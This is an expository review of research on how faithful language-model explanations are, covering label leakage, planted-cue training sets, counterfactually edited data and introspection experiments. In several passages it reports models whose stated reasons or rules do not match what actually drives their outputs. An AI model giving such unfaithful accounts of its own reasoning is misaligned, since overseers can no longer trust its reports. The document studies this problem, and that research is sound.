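Free-text explanations often reveal the label. An observer who reads "The reviewer clearly loved it" can infer that the model chose "positive" without seeing the review. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, call this label leakage. It makes simulatability, which is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour, harder to measure, because the observer can read off the answer without learning why the model gave it.

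Hase and colleagues used another T5-Base model as the observer. For every example, it tried to predict the explained model's output $\hat y$ from the input $x$ and the explanation $\hat e$ together, from the input alone, and from the explanation alone. An explanation counts as leaking if the observer gets the output right from the explanation alone. The gain from an explanation is

$$g = \mathbb{1}[\hat y \mid x, \hat e] - \mathbb{1}[\hat y \mid x]$$

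where each term is 1 if the observer predicts correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The leakage-adjusted score averages the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, then gives the two averages equal weight:

$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar g_{\text{leaking}} + \bar g_{\text{non-leaking}}\right)$$

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations reveal the label. The observer's accuracy rises by 30 percentage points on those 80 and doesn't change on the other 20. The raw gain is $0.8 \times 30 + 0.2 \times 0 = 24$ points, and the adjusted gain is $(30 + 0)/2 = 15$ points.

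All 15 points still come from explanations that give away the label. The adjustment limits how much a large leaking group can contribute, but doesn't remove its contribution. If the 30-point gain had instead come from the 20 non-leaking explanations, the raw gain would have been only 6 points, but the adjusted gain would still have been 15. To tell whether explanations help without revealing the answer, readers therefore need to look at the two averages separately.

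The equal weighting also makes the score unstable when nearly all explanations leak. Hase and colleagues estimate that about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E and 97% of those in e-SNLI leak. If 97 of 100 explanations leak, one more correct prediction among the other three would raise the adjusted score by about 17 points, while one more among the 97 would raise it by about half a point.

Hase and colleagues don't consider leakage a fault, since a good reason for an answer will usually point to that answer. But adjusting for leakage can change a model's evaluation. On CoS-E, the observer predicted 92.3% of one joint model's outputs from its explanations, slightly more than the 90.1% for human explanations. After adjustment, the model's explanations scored −1.3, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the human explanations scored 14.7.

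Crowdworkers' ratings of the explanations rose with leakage but had little relation to the adjusted score. Training a model on such ratings might therefore produce explanations that reveal the answer more clearly without giving more information about its cause. Hase and colleagues also tried training models to help the observer while penalising leakage. In one case, this cut the share of leaking explanations from 85.6% to 75.2%, but only one of the four adjusted scores changed significantly.

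These T5 models are old, but leakage still affects evaluations that use modern language models as observers. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked observers such as Qwen-3.5-9B to predict the outputs of text classifiers. They balanced the test examples so that the classifier was right on half of them, so an observer that always gave the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, Qwen scored above 70% when given only the class names, without explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour. It must therefore have reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Explanations then added little to its score.

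Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0" is one way to stop observers from solving the task on their own. Poché and colleagues found that this rewards explanations that leak the hidden names. They created a dummy explanation that linked "Class_0" to "surgeon" but gave no information about how the classifier works. It beat every method that explained the classifier through concepts found in its activations. They recommend including a similar dummy in every comparison, along with extra examples where the classifier is wrong. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) applies simulatability to the explanations of current frontier models.

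### Does the explanation favour its own answer?

A leaking explanation at least makes clear which answer it supports. Zhao and Daumé (2025), in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, found that many explanations don't, so they can't explain why a model chose one answer over the other. Their task was to tell genuine hotel and product reviews from fake ones. In their opening example, GPT-4 cites a review's positive language both as a reason to think it genuine and as a reason it might be fake.

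Zhao and Daumé measure how far an explanation $e$ shifts the model towards its own answer $a$ and away from the opposite answer $\neg a$:

$$C(e) = \log\frac{M(a \mid q, e)}{M(\neg a \mid q, e)} - \log\frac{M(a \mid q)}{M(\neg a \mid q)}$$

$M$ is the probability that the model gives to an answer, and $q$ is the question, including the review. Suppose a model gives "genuine" a probability of 80% without the explanation in the prompt and 90% with it. With natural logarithms, the score is $2.20 - 1.39 = 0.81$. If the explanation instead lowers the probability to 60%, the score is −0.98.

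Scores were below zero for 85.6% of explanations from Mistral 7B, 75.4% from Llama-2 13B and 61.7% from Yi-1.5 9B. Zhao and Daumé call these explanations inconsistent and conclude that they are also unfaithful.

That conclusion seems too strong. In the example with a score of −0.98, the model still favours "genuine" after reading the explanation. A confident model can also get a low score from a trivial change, since a drop from 99.9% to 99% gives −2.3. Fine-tuning had made the models accurate at this task, so they may often have started out confident. The model has also already read the review, so an explanation that faithfully points to something in it needn't make the model surer.

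Zhao and Daumé then sampled 80 explanations for each review, ranked them by score, and trained the models to prefer the high-scoring ones. The average score rose for every model on both datasets. For Llama-2 on hotel reviews, it went from −3.9 to 2.7.

To check whether the new explanations were also more faithful, they trained student models to imitate the original model (the teacher). Each student saw 10 or 20 reviews with the teacher's answers and explanations, then predicted the teacher's answers to new reviews without explanations that could give those answers away. In all six comparisons, students trained with the new explanations matched the teacher better than those trained with the old ones, by 1.5 to 9.7 points on the F1 score, a measure of accuracy.

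This is good evidence that the new explanations were more useful to the students. But the teachers were right most of the time, with F1 scores of 93–94%, so a student that got better at spotting fake reviews would also agree with its teacher more often. The explanations could have taught that skill even if the teachers relied on other clues.

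## Training sets in which a planted cue predicts the label

Researchers can also control what a model learns by choosing training data in which two features predict the label equally well. They then test the model on inputs where the features disagree. If the training data also contain explanations, the same method can show whether learning to give the right reasons makes a model use them.

### Two features that always go together

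Suppose a model sorts texts into classes X and Y. Every X text in its training data is Spanish code (computer code with the words in Spanish), and every Y text is English prose. The model could sort these texts perfectly by language or by whether they are code, so its accuracy on more texts like these can't show which feature it uses. Testing it on English code and Spanish prose, which are missing from the training data, can show which one it relies on.

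| | Spanish | English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code | Training, labelled X | Test: X if the model goes by code, Y if it goes by language |
| Prose | Test: Y if the model goes by code, X if it goes by language | Training, labelled Y |

In 2026, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, on data in which a planted cue predicted the label. The model learned to sort by language and put Spanish prose in the same class as Spanish code.

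The researchers ran similar contests between 37 features, including formality, negation, sycophancy and whether a passage contains a false claim. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, using the same topics for both classes so that the topic couldn't predict the class. Of the 666 possible pairs, 663 produced usable data. Each pair had two contests, one for each diagonal of the table.

To score a contest between features $A$ and $B$, they took the log-odds of the answer that $A$ predicts over the answer that $B$ predicts, and averaged them over the two test cells:

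$$d_{AB} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\log\frac{P_1(A)}{P_1(B)} + \log\frac{P_2(A)}{P_2(B)}\right)$$

Here $P_1(A)$ is the probability the model gives to $A$'s answer in the first test cell. If a model gave the language answer a probability of 95% on Spanish prose and 88% on English code, the log-odds would be 2.94 and 1.99, for a score of about 2.5 in favour of language.

These scores turned out to be roughly differences between ratings, as with chess players. Each feature has a "strength" $s$, and

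$$d_{AB} \approx s_A - s_B$$

The researchers estimated each feature's strength from all the pairs but one, and correctly predicted the winner of the left-out pair 92.4% of the time. Language was among the strongest features. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest, so a classifier meant to detect lies could easily learn some other feature that happens to accompany them. The weak features mostly stayed weak in a 27-billion-parameter model, although harmfulness was stronger there.

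The model usually learned the same feature from both diagonals, but there were exceptions, so a feature's strength doesn't fully determine whether the model learns it. When one class contained confident, happy texts and the other hedged, sad texts, the model learned mood. It learned confidence when the pairing was switched, so that the confident texts were sad and the hedged texts happy. Such reversals were more common when the model represented the two features similarly, but the researchers couldn't work out what caused them. A result from one diagonal is therefore weaker evidence than the same result from both.

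Some prompts named a feature, for example by telling the model to classify passages by how many specific figures they contained and to ignore everything else. These prompts usually moved the fine-tuned model towards the named feature, but they hardly affected probes trained on the average activations for the passage. Naming the feature therefore seems to change how the model answers more than how it represents the text.

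This evidence is preliminary. AI tools did most of the coding, and the author expects at least one conclusion to be wrong but gives the overall story about an 80% chance of being right. The experiments recorded only whether the model chose X or Y, so they don't show whether a model that put Spanish prose in class X would have mentioned Spanish if asked why.

### Breaking the link with minimal edits

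Counterfactually augmented data are designed to remove this ambiguity. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, crowd workers had to edit film reviews so that the opposite label applied, while keeping each review coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "thoroughly captivating" to "thoroughly mind numbing", and another changed a rating from 3 stars to 8.

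*Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2021) recounts that a simple classifier trained on the original film reviews treated "horror" as one of the most negative words and "romance" as one of the most positive. The revised reviews reversed the label but kept the genre, so a negative review of a horror film became a positive one. In the combined data, each word appears equally often in positive and negative reviews, and classifiers trained on those data gave such words little weight.

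The effect on accuracy was large for a small neural network of a type that predates today's language models:

| Training reviews | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on edited reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Edited | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

The network trained on original reviews had an accuracy of 55.7% on edited reviews, which is close to guessing, so it must have relied heavily on words that the editors left alone. Part of the improvement from combining the original and edited sets may come from having twice as many reviews. BERT, an early pretrained language model, lost less accuracy on edited reviews.

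It may seem odd that a classifier would use genre at all when tone determines the label. Kaushik and colleagues explain this with a simple linear model. Suppose an unrecorded background factor $z$ affects both the tone of a review, $x_1$, and its mentions of genre, $x_2$, while the label $y$ depends only on tone:

$$x_1 = z + u_1, \qquad x_2 = z + u_2, \qquad y = x_1 + u_y$$

Each $u$ is independent random variation. If a regression sees $x_1$ exactly, it gives genre a weight of zero. Now suppose it sees tone only with added noise of variance $s$. When $z$ and each $u$ have variance 1, Kaushik and colleagues' general formula gives these weights:

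$$w_{\text{tone}} = \frac{3}{3+2s}, \qquad w_{\text{genre}} = \frac{s}{3+2s}$$

With no noise, the weights on tone and genre are 1 and 0. With $s = 1$ they are 0.6 and 0.2, and as the noise grows they approach 0 and 0.5. The regression gives weight to genre because its measurement of tone is noisy. A text classifier receives the whole review, but it learns to recognise tone from a limited number of examples, and Kaushik and colleagues argue that its mistakes act like noise.

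Editing a review changes its tone but not its genre, so genre does not predict the label in the combined data. Even a classifier that detects tone poorly gains nothing by using genre. Kaushik and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a model in which the label causes the tone instead, as when a reviewer's opinion shapes the wording. They acknowledge that real reviews are much messier than either model.

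Their experiments support the general idea. They trained a simple classifier on film reviews in which random words replaced the ones people had marked as relevant. Accuracy fell by about 11% on film reviews and 28.7% on Yelp reviews. Replacing the unmarked words instead lowered accuracy by about 10% on film reviews but raised it by 1.5% on Yelp reviews. The unmarked words had apparently helped the classifier with film reviews but slightly hurt it with Yelp reviews.

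### What happens when the edits miss something

An edit can also make a relevant word look irrelevant. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) gives the example of a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza, which implies that the two children near her are eating something. Changing "eating" to "drinking" in the second statement creates a contradiction, so a model trained on this pair can learn to rely only on the verb. The word "two" appears with both labels, just as "horror" does in the film reviews. The model may then fail to detect the contradiction created by changing "two" to "three".

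Joshi and He prove a version of this for a linear model. They divide the features that really indicate the label into those the editors change and those they leave alone. Under simplifying assumptions, training with the edits gives a larger error than training without them if the edited features account for less than about 77% of the total signal (measured by the squared length of the features' average values).

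They then fine-tuned RoBERTa, another early pretrained model, on sentence pairs with one kind of edit at a time. Every training set contained 1,400 examples. The columns below show accuracy on different kinds of edits.

| Training data | Inserted words | Replaced words | Negation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary examples | 74.9% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| Inserted words | 79.3% | 67.8% | 55.0% |
| Replaced words | 68.6% | 79.7% | 66.0% |

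Training on one kind of edit helped with that kind and hurt on the others, but not always. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, training on examples with replaced words raised accuracy on examples with changed quantities from 61.0% to 70.8%. But only a small share of the examples in that training set were edited. When Joshi and He combined more kinds of edits in a training set of fixed size, accuracy on a different dataset improved.

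Editors often disagree about what to change. When two workers revised the same film review, the positions they changed overlapped by only about a quarter on average. This suggests that a review usually contains several features that could justify its label, and one worker's edits won't cover them all. Editors can also introduce new shortcuts. If they often create contradictions by adding "not", a model can learn to treat negation as a sign of contradiction. Joshi and He found that the edited sentence pairs made this bias worse, along with a bias towards answering "entailment" when the sentences share many words.

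All these models output only labels. Checking what a model reports requires explanations in its output.

### Adding explanations that give the real reason

Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, trained models with and without explanations on data in which a planted cue perfectly predicted the label. For example, they selected social media posts so that every offensive post mentioned a username and no inoffensive post did. The labels were still correct, and people had written explanations giving the real reasons for them. The data corresponded to one diagonal of the two-by-two design and weren't cross-wired as the film reviews described earlier were.

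The cues in the main experiments were input length, a present-tense verb, a plural noun, and membership in a cluster of texts with similar embeddings. People would find the last one hard to notice by reading. Each training set had 1,000 examples. The researchers tested the models on 500 ordinary examples, where the cue no longer predicted the label, and compared their accuracy with that of models trained on ordinary data.

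These are the average losses in accuracy for the largest GPT-3 model, in percentage points:

| Task | Loss without explanations | Loss with explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does one sentence entail another? (e-SNLI) | 20.3 | 4.9 |
| Is a factual claim true? (CREAK) | 15.1 | 6.0 |
| Is a post offensive? (SBIC) | 11.2 | 4.7 |
| Which sentence makes more sense? (ComVE) | 5.1 | 3.9 |

Training with explanations also reduced the correlation between the cue and the model's labels, from 0.49 to 0.18 on e-SNLI. In one example, a post mentioned a username and expressed excitement about a new *Planet of the Apes* film, and a model trained without explanations called it offensive. The model trained with explanations wrote that the post implied nothing offensive and labelled it correctly.

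This may have worked because the model wrote its explanation before its label. A username helps predict the label "offensive", but it doesn't help predict a sentence about what the post implies. To write that sentence, the model has to use the content of the post, and it can then base the label on what it has written. Ludan and colleagues similarly suggest that explanations direct the model towards features people consider relevant.

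When the training data had no planted cue, training with explanations lowered accuracy on three of the four tasks, by 1 to 4 points for the largest model. The smallest GPT-3 model lost 13.2 points on average. On ComVE, where the cues did little harm, the model trained without explanations remained slightly more accurate even on the skewed data. In a test with one cue on e-SNLI, explanations helped only when the correlation between cue and label exceeded about 0.8.

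The clearest failure was on SBIC with length as the cue. Explanations raised accuracy only from 50.4% to 53.4%, and the correlation between length and label was still 0.67. The training explanations for offensive posts described what the posts implied. A model trained to imitate them might invent an insulting implication for a long but harmless post, which would mask the influence of length. It might instead write that the post implied nothing offensive but still label it offensive, and a reader would then see that something was wrong.

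Ludan and colleagues measure only the labels in their main results, so those results don't distinguish these outcomes. They also say they don't claim that the human explanations make the model's own explanations faithful. A simple check would be to read the model's explanations for the mistaken labels, since the experimenters know which cue influenced each one.

To find out whether the content of the explanations mattered, Ludan and colleagues repeated the training on CREAK and e-SNLI with each explanation replaced by one from another example with the same label. On average, training on the skewed sets with the proper explanations gave accuracy 10.25 points higher than training without explanations, while the swapped explanations gave accuracy 2.85 points higher. They suggest that even irrelevant text might make the model rely less on the cue, but they didn't test this.

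Swapped explanations still carry some information about the label, because the wording of e-SNLI explanations often reveals it whatever the sentences are about. A model trained on swapped explanations could use the cue to choose an explanation typical of one label and then write that label.

The average correlation with the cue makes the swapped explanations look better than they were. For CREAK, the correlations were 0.46 with length, 0.32 with tense and −0.43 with the embedding cluster. These average 0.12 because the negative value offsets the others. Ignoring the signs, the average is 0.40, compared with 0.25 for proper explanations. The negative sign may just reflect the arbitrary numbering of the clusters.

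### When explanation training increases the use of shortcuts

Ross and colleagues got less encouraging results with cues that occur naturally in their datasets. In sentence pairs, for instance, "sleeping" and "nobody" often appear in contradictions, and pairs that share many words are often entailments. They collected "easy" test questions, where such cues point to the right answer, and "hard" ones, where they point to a wrong answer. A large gap in accuracy between the two suggests that a model relies on the cues.

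The experiments covered over 700 models of six types, with between 140 and 774 million parameters. With few sentence pairs to learn from, explanations made the BART and GPT-2 models more robust. With more data, up to 100,000 pairs, explanations made most models do worse on at least some of the tests. BART-large was the exception. Results for T5 were mixed, as were those for commonsense questions. Within each family, larger models generally benefited more or suffered less.

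The improvements were also small. With 1,000 training pairs, BART-large got 73.8% of the hard questions right. True explanations raised this by 2.0 points (standard error 0.9), while shuffled explanations lowered it by 2.5 (standard error 1.6). Ludan and colleagues had found a small benefit from shuffled explanations, but they swapped explanations only between examples with the same label. Ross and colleagues mention no such restriction, so their shuffled explanations may have been more misleading.

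On commonsense questions, BART-large did 2.2 points better on the hard set when trained on explanations of why the right answer was right, but 3.7 points worse when trained on explanations of why the other answers were wrong. Shortening the longer explanations didn't eliminate the drop. Ross and colleagues suggest that explanations of wrong answers contain less material related to the right one.

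The results of Ross and colleagues conflict less with those of Ludan and colleagues than the headline findings suggest. Ludan and colleagues used 1,000 examples throughout, and at that size Ross and colleagues also found benefits for several models on sentence pairs. They found harm mainly with amounts of data that Ludan and colleagues didn't try.

Other differences between the experiments could also have affected the results:

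| | Ludan and colleagues | Ross and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order | Explanation, then label | Label, then explanation |
| Largest model | 175 billion parameters | 774 million parameters |
| Cue | Planted, and perfectly predicts the label | Natural, and only partly predicts the label |

The order seems especially important, because a label written first can't depend on the explanation. Learning to explain can still change the label indirectly, because the same parameters produce both, but the model can choose the label from a shortcut and write the explanation from the content of the sentences. Ross and colleagues put the label first because earlier work had found that this order performed better.

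Size probably matters as well. Ludan and colleagues tried small T5 and BART models, and explanations reduced the models' reliance on the cues without improving their accuracy. Order, size and cue all changed together, so we can't tell from these experiments how much each contributed. Training the same model on the same cue, in both orders and with both small and large datasets, would help separate their effects.

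Ross and colleagues also concentrated on the labels and didn't analyse the explanations the models wrote. This omission matters most where training on explanations made models rely more on shortcuts. Such a model might label a pair "contradiction" because it contains "nobody", but then write a sensible sentence about why the two scenes can't both happen. Training it to explain would then have made it less reliable while giving readers a reason to trust it more.

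### Putting the right reason in the input

In *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, Hase and Bansal (2021) asked whether a model can use a correct explanation when given one. They designed an artificial task in which they controlled exactly what determined the label.

Each input is a list of 20 numbers. The first number, called the index, stands for two pairs of numbers. The second, called the indicator, determines which pair to compare. The label is 1 if the first member of that pair appears in the list more often than the second.

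One list begins with 962 and 1. The index 962 stands for the pairs (80, 40) and (17, 27), and the indicator 1 selects (80, 40). The list contains 80 twice and 40 once, so the label is 1. It also contains more 17s than 27s, so a model that counted the wrong pair would still predict the correct label by luck.

The standard explanation is the index followed by all four numbers. It doesn't identify which pair counts, so the model has to combine it with the indicator. In this experiment, a search system finds explanations attached to earlier training examples and adds them to the input, so the model doesn't write explanations itself.

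When the search worked, explanations made RoBERTa much more accurate. With 5,000 training examples and 500 different indexes, it scored about 62% without explanations and over 98% with them. Training on ten times as many examples without explanations raised its accuracy only to 87%.

Hase and Bansal then varied how often the two pairs agreed during training, and whether the explanation contained both pairs or only the one that determined the label. They always gave the model the right explanation. In the test data, the pairs agreed half the time.

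| Explanation | Pairs agree half the time in training | Pairs always agree in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both pairs | Over 99% | About 75% |
| Only the pair that counts | About 75% | About 75% |

A model that ignored the indicator would score 75%. If it always counted the first pair, it would be right whenever that pair mattered and half the time when it didn't. Hase and Bansal think the model more likely answered 1 whenever either pair pointed to 1, which would also give 75%.

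When the pairs always agree in training, counting the wrong pair still gives the right answer, so the model can answer correctly without learning what the indicator means. It is more surprising that the model failed when the pairs often disagreed and the explanation contained only the right numbers. A person would take those numbers as the ones to count, but Hase and Bansal point out that for the model they were just more numbers at the end of a list. That explains why the short explanation could fail, but not why the model learned to use the longer one.

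In the failed cases with only the relevant pair, the input always contained the correct reason, but the model didn't use it properly. A correct explanation therefore helps only if the model can turn it into a decision.

Hase and Bansal expected language models to learn to interpret explanations during pretraining, by reading text in which descriptions precede the things they describe. The 2026 experiments are consistent with this, since naming a feature in ordinary English usually made Qwen3-1.7B more likely to use it, even though both features fitted all the training labels. But a model that can interpret explanations may not benefit from them. On e-SNLI and two other real datasets, Hase and Bansal found no significant improvement from adding explanations of other examples, perhaps because those explanations contained little that applied to new cases.

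### Asking a model for the rule it learned

Researchers can train a model to follow a known rule and then ask it what the rule is. Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) did this in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, using rules such as "contains the word 'lizard'" or "contains a digit". Each input was a string of five words or numbers, which the model had to label true or false.

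The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these tasks and kept ten kinds of rule that it had learned perfectly on ordinary inputs. Its answers could still fit other rules. For example, a model that seems to look for the word "cat" might also accept the Spanish "gato". They therefore trained it further on inputs altered to distinguish between such rules. It was then over 90% accurate on both ordinary and altered inputs for all ten kinds.

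The model then had to state the rule in its own words. The researchers accepted a rule other than the intended one if it predicted the model's behaviour equally well. GPT-3 scored 0% on all ten kinds of rule. When it had to choose between two statements of the rule, it beat chance on only about half of the ten kinds.

Next, they held out some kinds of rule, fine-tuned the model on correct statements of the others, and tested it on the held-out kinds. This raised the multiple-choice score above chance for nine of the ten kinds. When the model had to write the rule, it still scored 0% on seven kinds and above 15% on only one.

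A reader who believed the model's statements would have been misled about a rule that it applied almost perfectly. The model may not have had access to its rule, so the failure doesn't show that it knowingly gave a different one. It may also have lacked the skill to put a rule into words, since GPT-3 had no training in following instructions. Sherburn and colleagues did most of this work by June 2023, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

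The model also may not have learned exactly the intended rules. To check, the researchers left one kind of altered input out of the training and tested the model on it. When the left-out alteration added text formatting, the model was over 90% accurate on only three of the ten kinds of rule. A statement of the intended rule might therefore have described the model's behavior slightly inaccurately.

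GPT-4, without any fine-tuning, did much better. It inferred rules from labelled examples in the prompt. For the three kinds of rule it followed best, it stated the rule correctly 71.9% of the time, compared with 7.3% for GPT-3 in the same test. But the examples were still in the prompt when it stated the rule, so it could have worked out the rule from them as a person would, without any access to how it had labelled the inputs. Sherburn and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't rule this out.

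The same problem affects the fine-tuned GPT-3, whose prompts also contained labelled examples. This makes its failure more striking, because it couldn't state the rule even with evidence for it in the prompt. To interpret a success, researchers would need to remove the examples and ask about a rule that the model could know only from its fine-tuning. The code and language data would suit this well, because a task described only as sorting texts into X and Y doesn't reveal whether the model learned to go by code or by language. A model that reliably gave the right answer would therefore have to be using something it had learned.

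## Explanations taken from another model or an earlier version

Researchers can teach a model to state what influences it by fine-tuning it on correct statements about its own behaviour. But fine-tuning changes the model, so by the end those statements describe an earlier version. Where the model's current behaviour differs from those statements, researchers can check which of the two its own explanations match. The training sets with planted cues allow the same kind of check, since they also create differences between two things that normally agree.

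### Labels from a model's earlier self

Guo and colleagues ran this test in *Introspective Coupling*, mainly on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. On the earlier question about Titan's atmosphere, for example, the original model might answer "methane" when the prompt contains a hint pointing to methane, and "nitrogen" when it doesn't. The researchers ask how the answer would change without the hint. The correct reply, or label, is that it would change to nitrogen, which they work out from the two answers. They don't reward the model for bringing up the hint unprompted.

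Suppose that fine-tuning on thousands of such labels leaves the model answering "nitrogen" with or without the hint. The correct reply is then that the answer wouldn't change. If the model still replies that it would change to nitrogen, it is describing how it behaved before the fine-tuning.

The training minimises a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_M(e \mid q)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{M_0}(y \mid x)\,\|\,p_M(y \mid x)\big)\big]$$

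Here $M_0$ is the original model and $M$ is the model being trained. The first term is small when $M$ gives a high probability to the label $e$ as the reply to $q$, the question about removing the cue. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises changes in behaviour, using the KL divergence to measure how far $M$'s probabilities for ordinary answers $y$ have moved from those of $M_0$. The penalty reduces the drift in behaviour but doesn't eliminate it, and the remaining drift makes the test possible.

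Guo and colleagues use two scores. Behavioural match is the share of test questions on which the trained and original models agree both with and without the cue. Explanation match is the share of explanations that correctly state both whether a given model's answer would change and what it would be. They calculate explanation match against the original model's behaviour ("Orig") and against the trained model's current behaviour ("Self"). If Self is higher than Orig, they call this introspective coupling, because no training label came from the trained model's current behaviour.

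They tested three tasks. The last column covers only cases where the old and current behaviour call for different explanations.

| Task | What the model decides | Cue | Explanations that match current behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU questions | Which of four options is right | A line such as "Hint: A" | 79% |
| Reddit posts about personal disputes | Whether the writer was in the wrong | An opening instruction that affects whether the story reads as the user's own | 82% |
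| Harmless and harmful requests | Whether to comply or refuse | A sentence about the user's role, such as helping at a children's homework club | 63% |

On the MMLU questions, the model's explanations matched its own behaviour about 88% of the time and the original model's 78.5% of the time. Before any explanation training, Qwen3-8B scored only 14–18% on the three tasks, even with worked examples in the prompt. On MMLU, explanations from four other models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, also matched current behaviour more often than original behaviour.

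Without the penalty, the advantage reversed, and the explanations matched the original model better than the trained one. The trained model's behaviour also drifted much further. During training on MMLU, behavioural match settled at about 54% without the penalty and 86% with it.

Guo and colleagues tested whether the trained model's behaviour had simply become easier to predict. They trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen on the trained model's answers and on explanation labels made from them. The copy explained the trained model correctly 78.5% of the time, no better than the trained model had explained the original. The trained model also did well at identifying both answers that would change and answers that wouldn't, so it hadn't just learned to give the same reply every time.

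The fresh copy's explanations also matched its own behaviour better than the behaviour its labels described. This suggests that a model may work out its own answer to the plain question when it has to say what it would answer without the hint. Doing so predicts the labels well if they describe a similar model, and it would also make the model's explanations shift when its answers later shift.

### Labels that are wrong, or that describe Llama

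Guo and colleagues propose that coupling depends on how well the labels agree with the model's current behaviour throughout training. They first varied the penalty's weight, $\lambda$. The advantage appeared once $\lambda$ reached about 0.005, roughly where behavioural match rose sharply. But a model that stays close to its original behaviour also stays close to the labels, so they couldn't tell from this experiment which kind of closeness mattered.

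To separate them, they made new labels at every training step. Each label described the model's current behaviour with a set probability and otherwise gave a random wrong answer. The model's behaviour matched the original model's about 50% of the time throughout. When at least 70% of the labels were right about current behaviour, the explanations matched current behaviour better than original behaviour. At 60% or below, both scores collapsed. Coupling therefore doesn't require the model to stay close to its original behaviour.

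The 70% threshold probably isn't general. For this experiment, Guo and colleagues used five times their usual learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the model's parameters. At the usual rate, even very noisy labels did little harm to the explanations. When 60% of the labels are right, the model's current behaviour is still the best guess at the next label, so the collapse may come from the difficulty of learning from noise at a high learning rate.

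In the most thorough mismatch, Guo and colleagues replaced a growing share of Qwen's labels with labels describing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while the penalty kept the trained model's behaviour close to Qwen's. The two models' labels agreed on only 53% of examples. When every label came from Llama, the trained model's explanations matched its own behaviour 69% of the time, down from 88% with Qwen's labels. The explanations still matched the trained model's behaviour better than they matched Llama's or the original Qwen's.

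A model that had only learned to imitate its labels would have matched Llama best. The drop from 88% to 69% shows that the wrong labels still did some damage.

In this experiment, training on descriptions of Llama didn't make the model behave more like Llama. Whatever the share of Llama labels, the trained model's behaviour matched Llama's about 55% of the time and the original Qwen's about 80% of the time. This is evidence against the possibility that explanations and behaviour come to agree because the behaviour shifts towards what the model has learned to say.

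The Llama result is hard to reconcile with a 70% threshold, since the labels probably matched behaviour much less than 70% of the time. The learning rates and the types of error differed. Llama's answer can often be predicted from the question, unlike a random wrong option. Guo and colleagues didn't test whether either difference explains the result.

### Evidence against the proposed cause

Guo and colleagues report another result that counts against their hypothesis. They trained models at six learning rates on the MMLU task. At higher rates, the behaviour drifted further from the original and therefore from the labels, so the advantage for current behaviour should have shrunk. Instead, the advantage grew, and it was absent at the lowest rate.

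Some of that growth is arithmetic. Let $d$ be the share of questions on which old and current behaviour call for different explanations. Among those questions, let $s$ be the share of explanations that match current behaviour and $o$ the share that match old behaviour. On all other questions, an explanation is right about both or neither, so

$$\text{Self} - \text{Orig} = d\,(s - o)$$

If $s$ is 79% and $o$ is 21%, the advantage is 5.8 points when $d$ is 10% and 23.2 points when $d$ is 40%. The advantage can therefore grow just because the behaviour has drifted further. Percentages like those in the table, which cover only the questions where the behaviours differ, therefore measure coupling better than the overall advantage does.

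However, the arithmetic doesn't reconcile the results with the hypothesis. If coupling needs labels that agree with current behaviour, $s$ should fall below $o$ when the drift becomes large, as it did without the penalty. With the penalty, $s$ stayed above $o$ at high learning rates.

The number of parameters that training can change also matters. Guo and colleagues tried LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. A setting called the rank determines how many are added. At ranks up to 80, the behaviour drifted but the explanations didn't favour current behaviour. That advantage appeared at rank 96 and kept growing up to rank 256, the highest they tried.

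### Inside the network, and on questions about nothing

If the model produces its explanation by working out its own answer, the same internal activity should affect both. Guo and colleagues tested this by copying activations between runs, a technique called activation patching. They paired two MMLU prompts containing the same hint, where removing the hint would change the answer to one but not the other. They then copied the activation at one layer and token from the first run (the source) into the second (the target) and measured the effect on the answer:

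$$\text{effect} = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{target}}}{\ell_{\text{source}} - \ell_{\text{target}}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the network's raw score for an output. An effect of 0 means the copied activation left the score unchanged, and 1 means it fully reproduced the source's score. They repeated the procedure with the questions about removing the hint and measured the effect on whether the model said its answer would change.

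Across layers and tokens, the effects on answer and explanation had a correlation of 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty, 0.53 in the model trained without it, and 0.20 in the original Qwen. The model trained without the penalty is the more informative comparison, because it had also learned to explain, while the original could barely do the task.

The 0.89 applies to the answer the model gives with the hint present. Guo and colleagues also tested the answer it gives without the hint, which is the one the explanation has to state. The effects on this answer were smaller, and they correlated with the effects on the explanation in only one direction of copying. This test was noisier because the two prompts no longer shared the tokens being patched, but the difference between the directions remains unexplained.

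A test with nonsense questions gives stronger evidence that the explanations draw on the model's own answers. One question asked which "microphase" label a "sorvian crystal specimen" should have, with options such as "Tilmare-zi". Guo and colleagues trained the model to give arbitrary answers to such questions, alongside the usual explanation training on MMLU, but never showed it explanations for those answers. They then added hints and asked the model how its answers would change without the hints.

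The model's explanations were right 90.5% of the time on the nonsense questions it had trained on and 79.8% of the time on new ones. A model with the same explanation training but no nonsense questions explained this model's behaviour no better than chance. General knowledge and a learned idea of a good reason don't help with questions about made-up things such as a sorvian crystal. On the new questions, the model usually followed the hint, so a correct explanation had to state which option it would have picked without the hint. The model could work that out by choosing again as though the hint weren't there.

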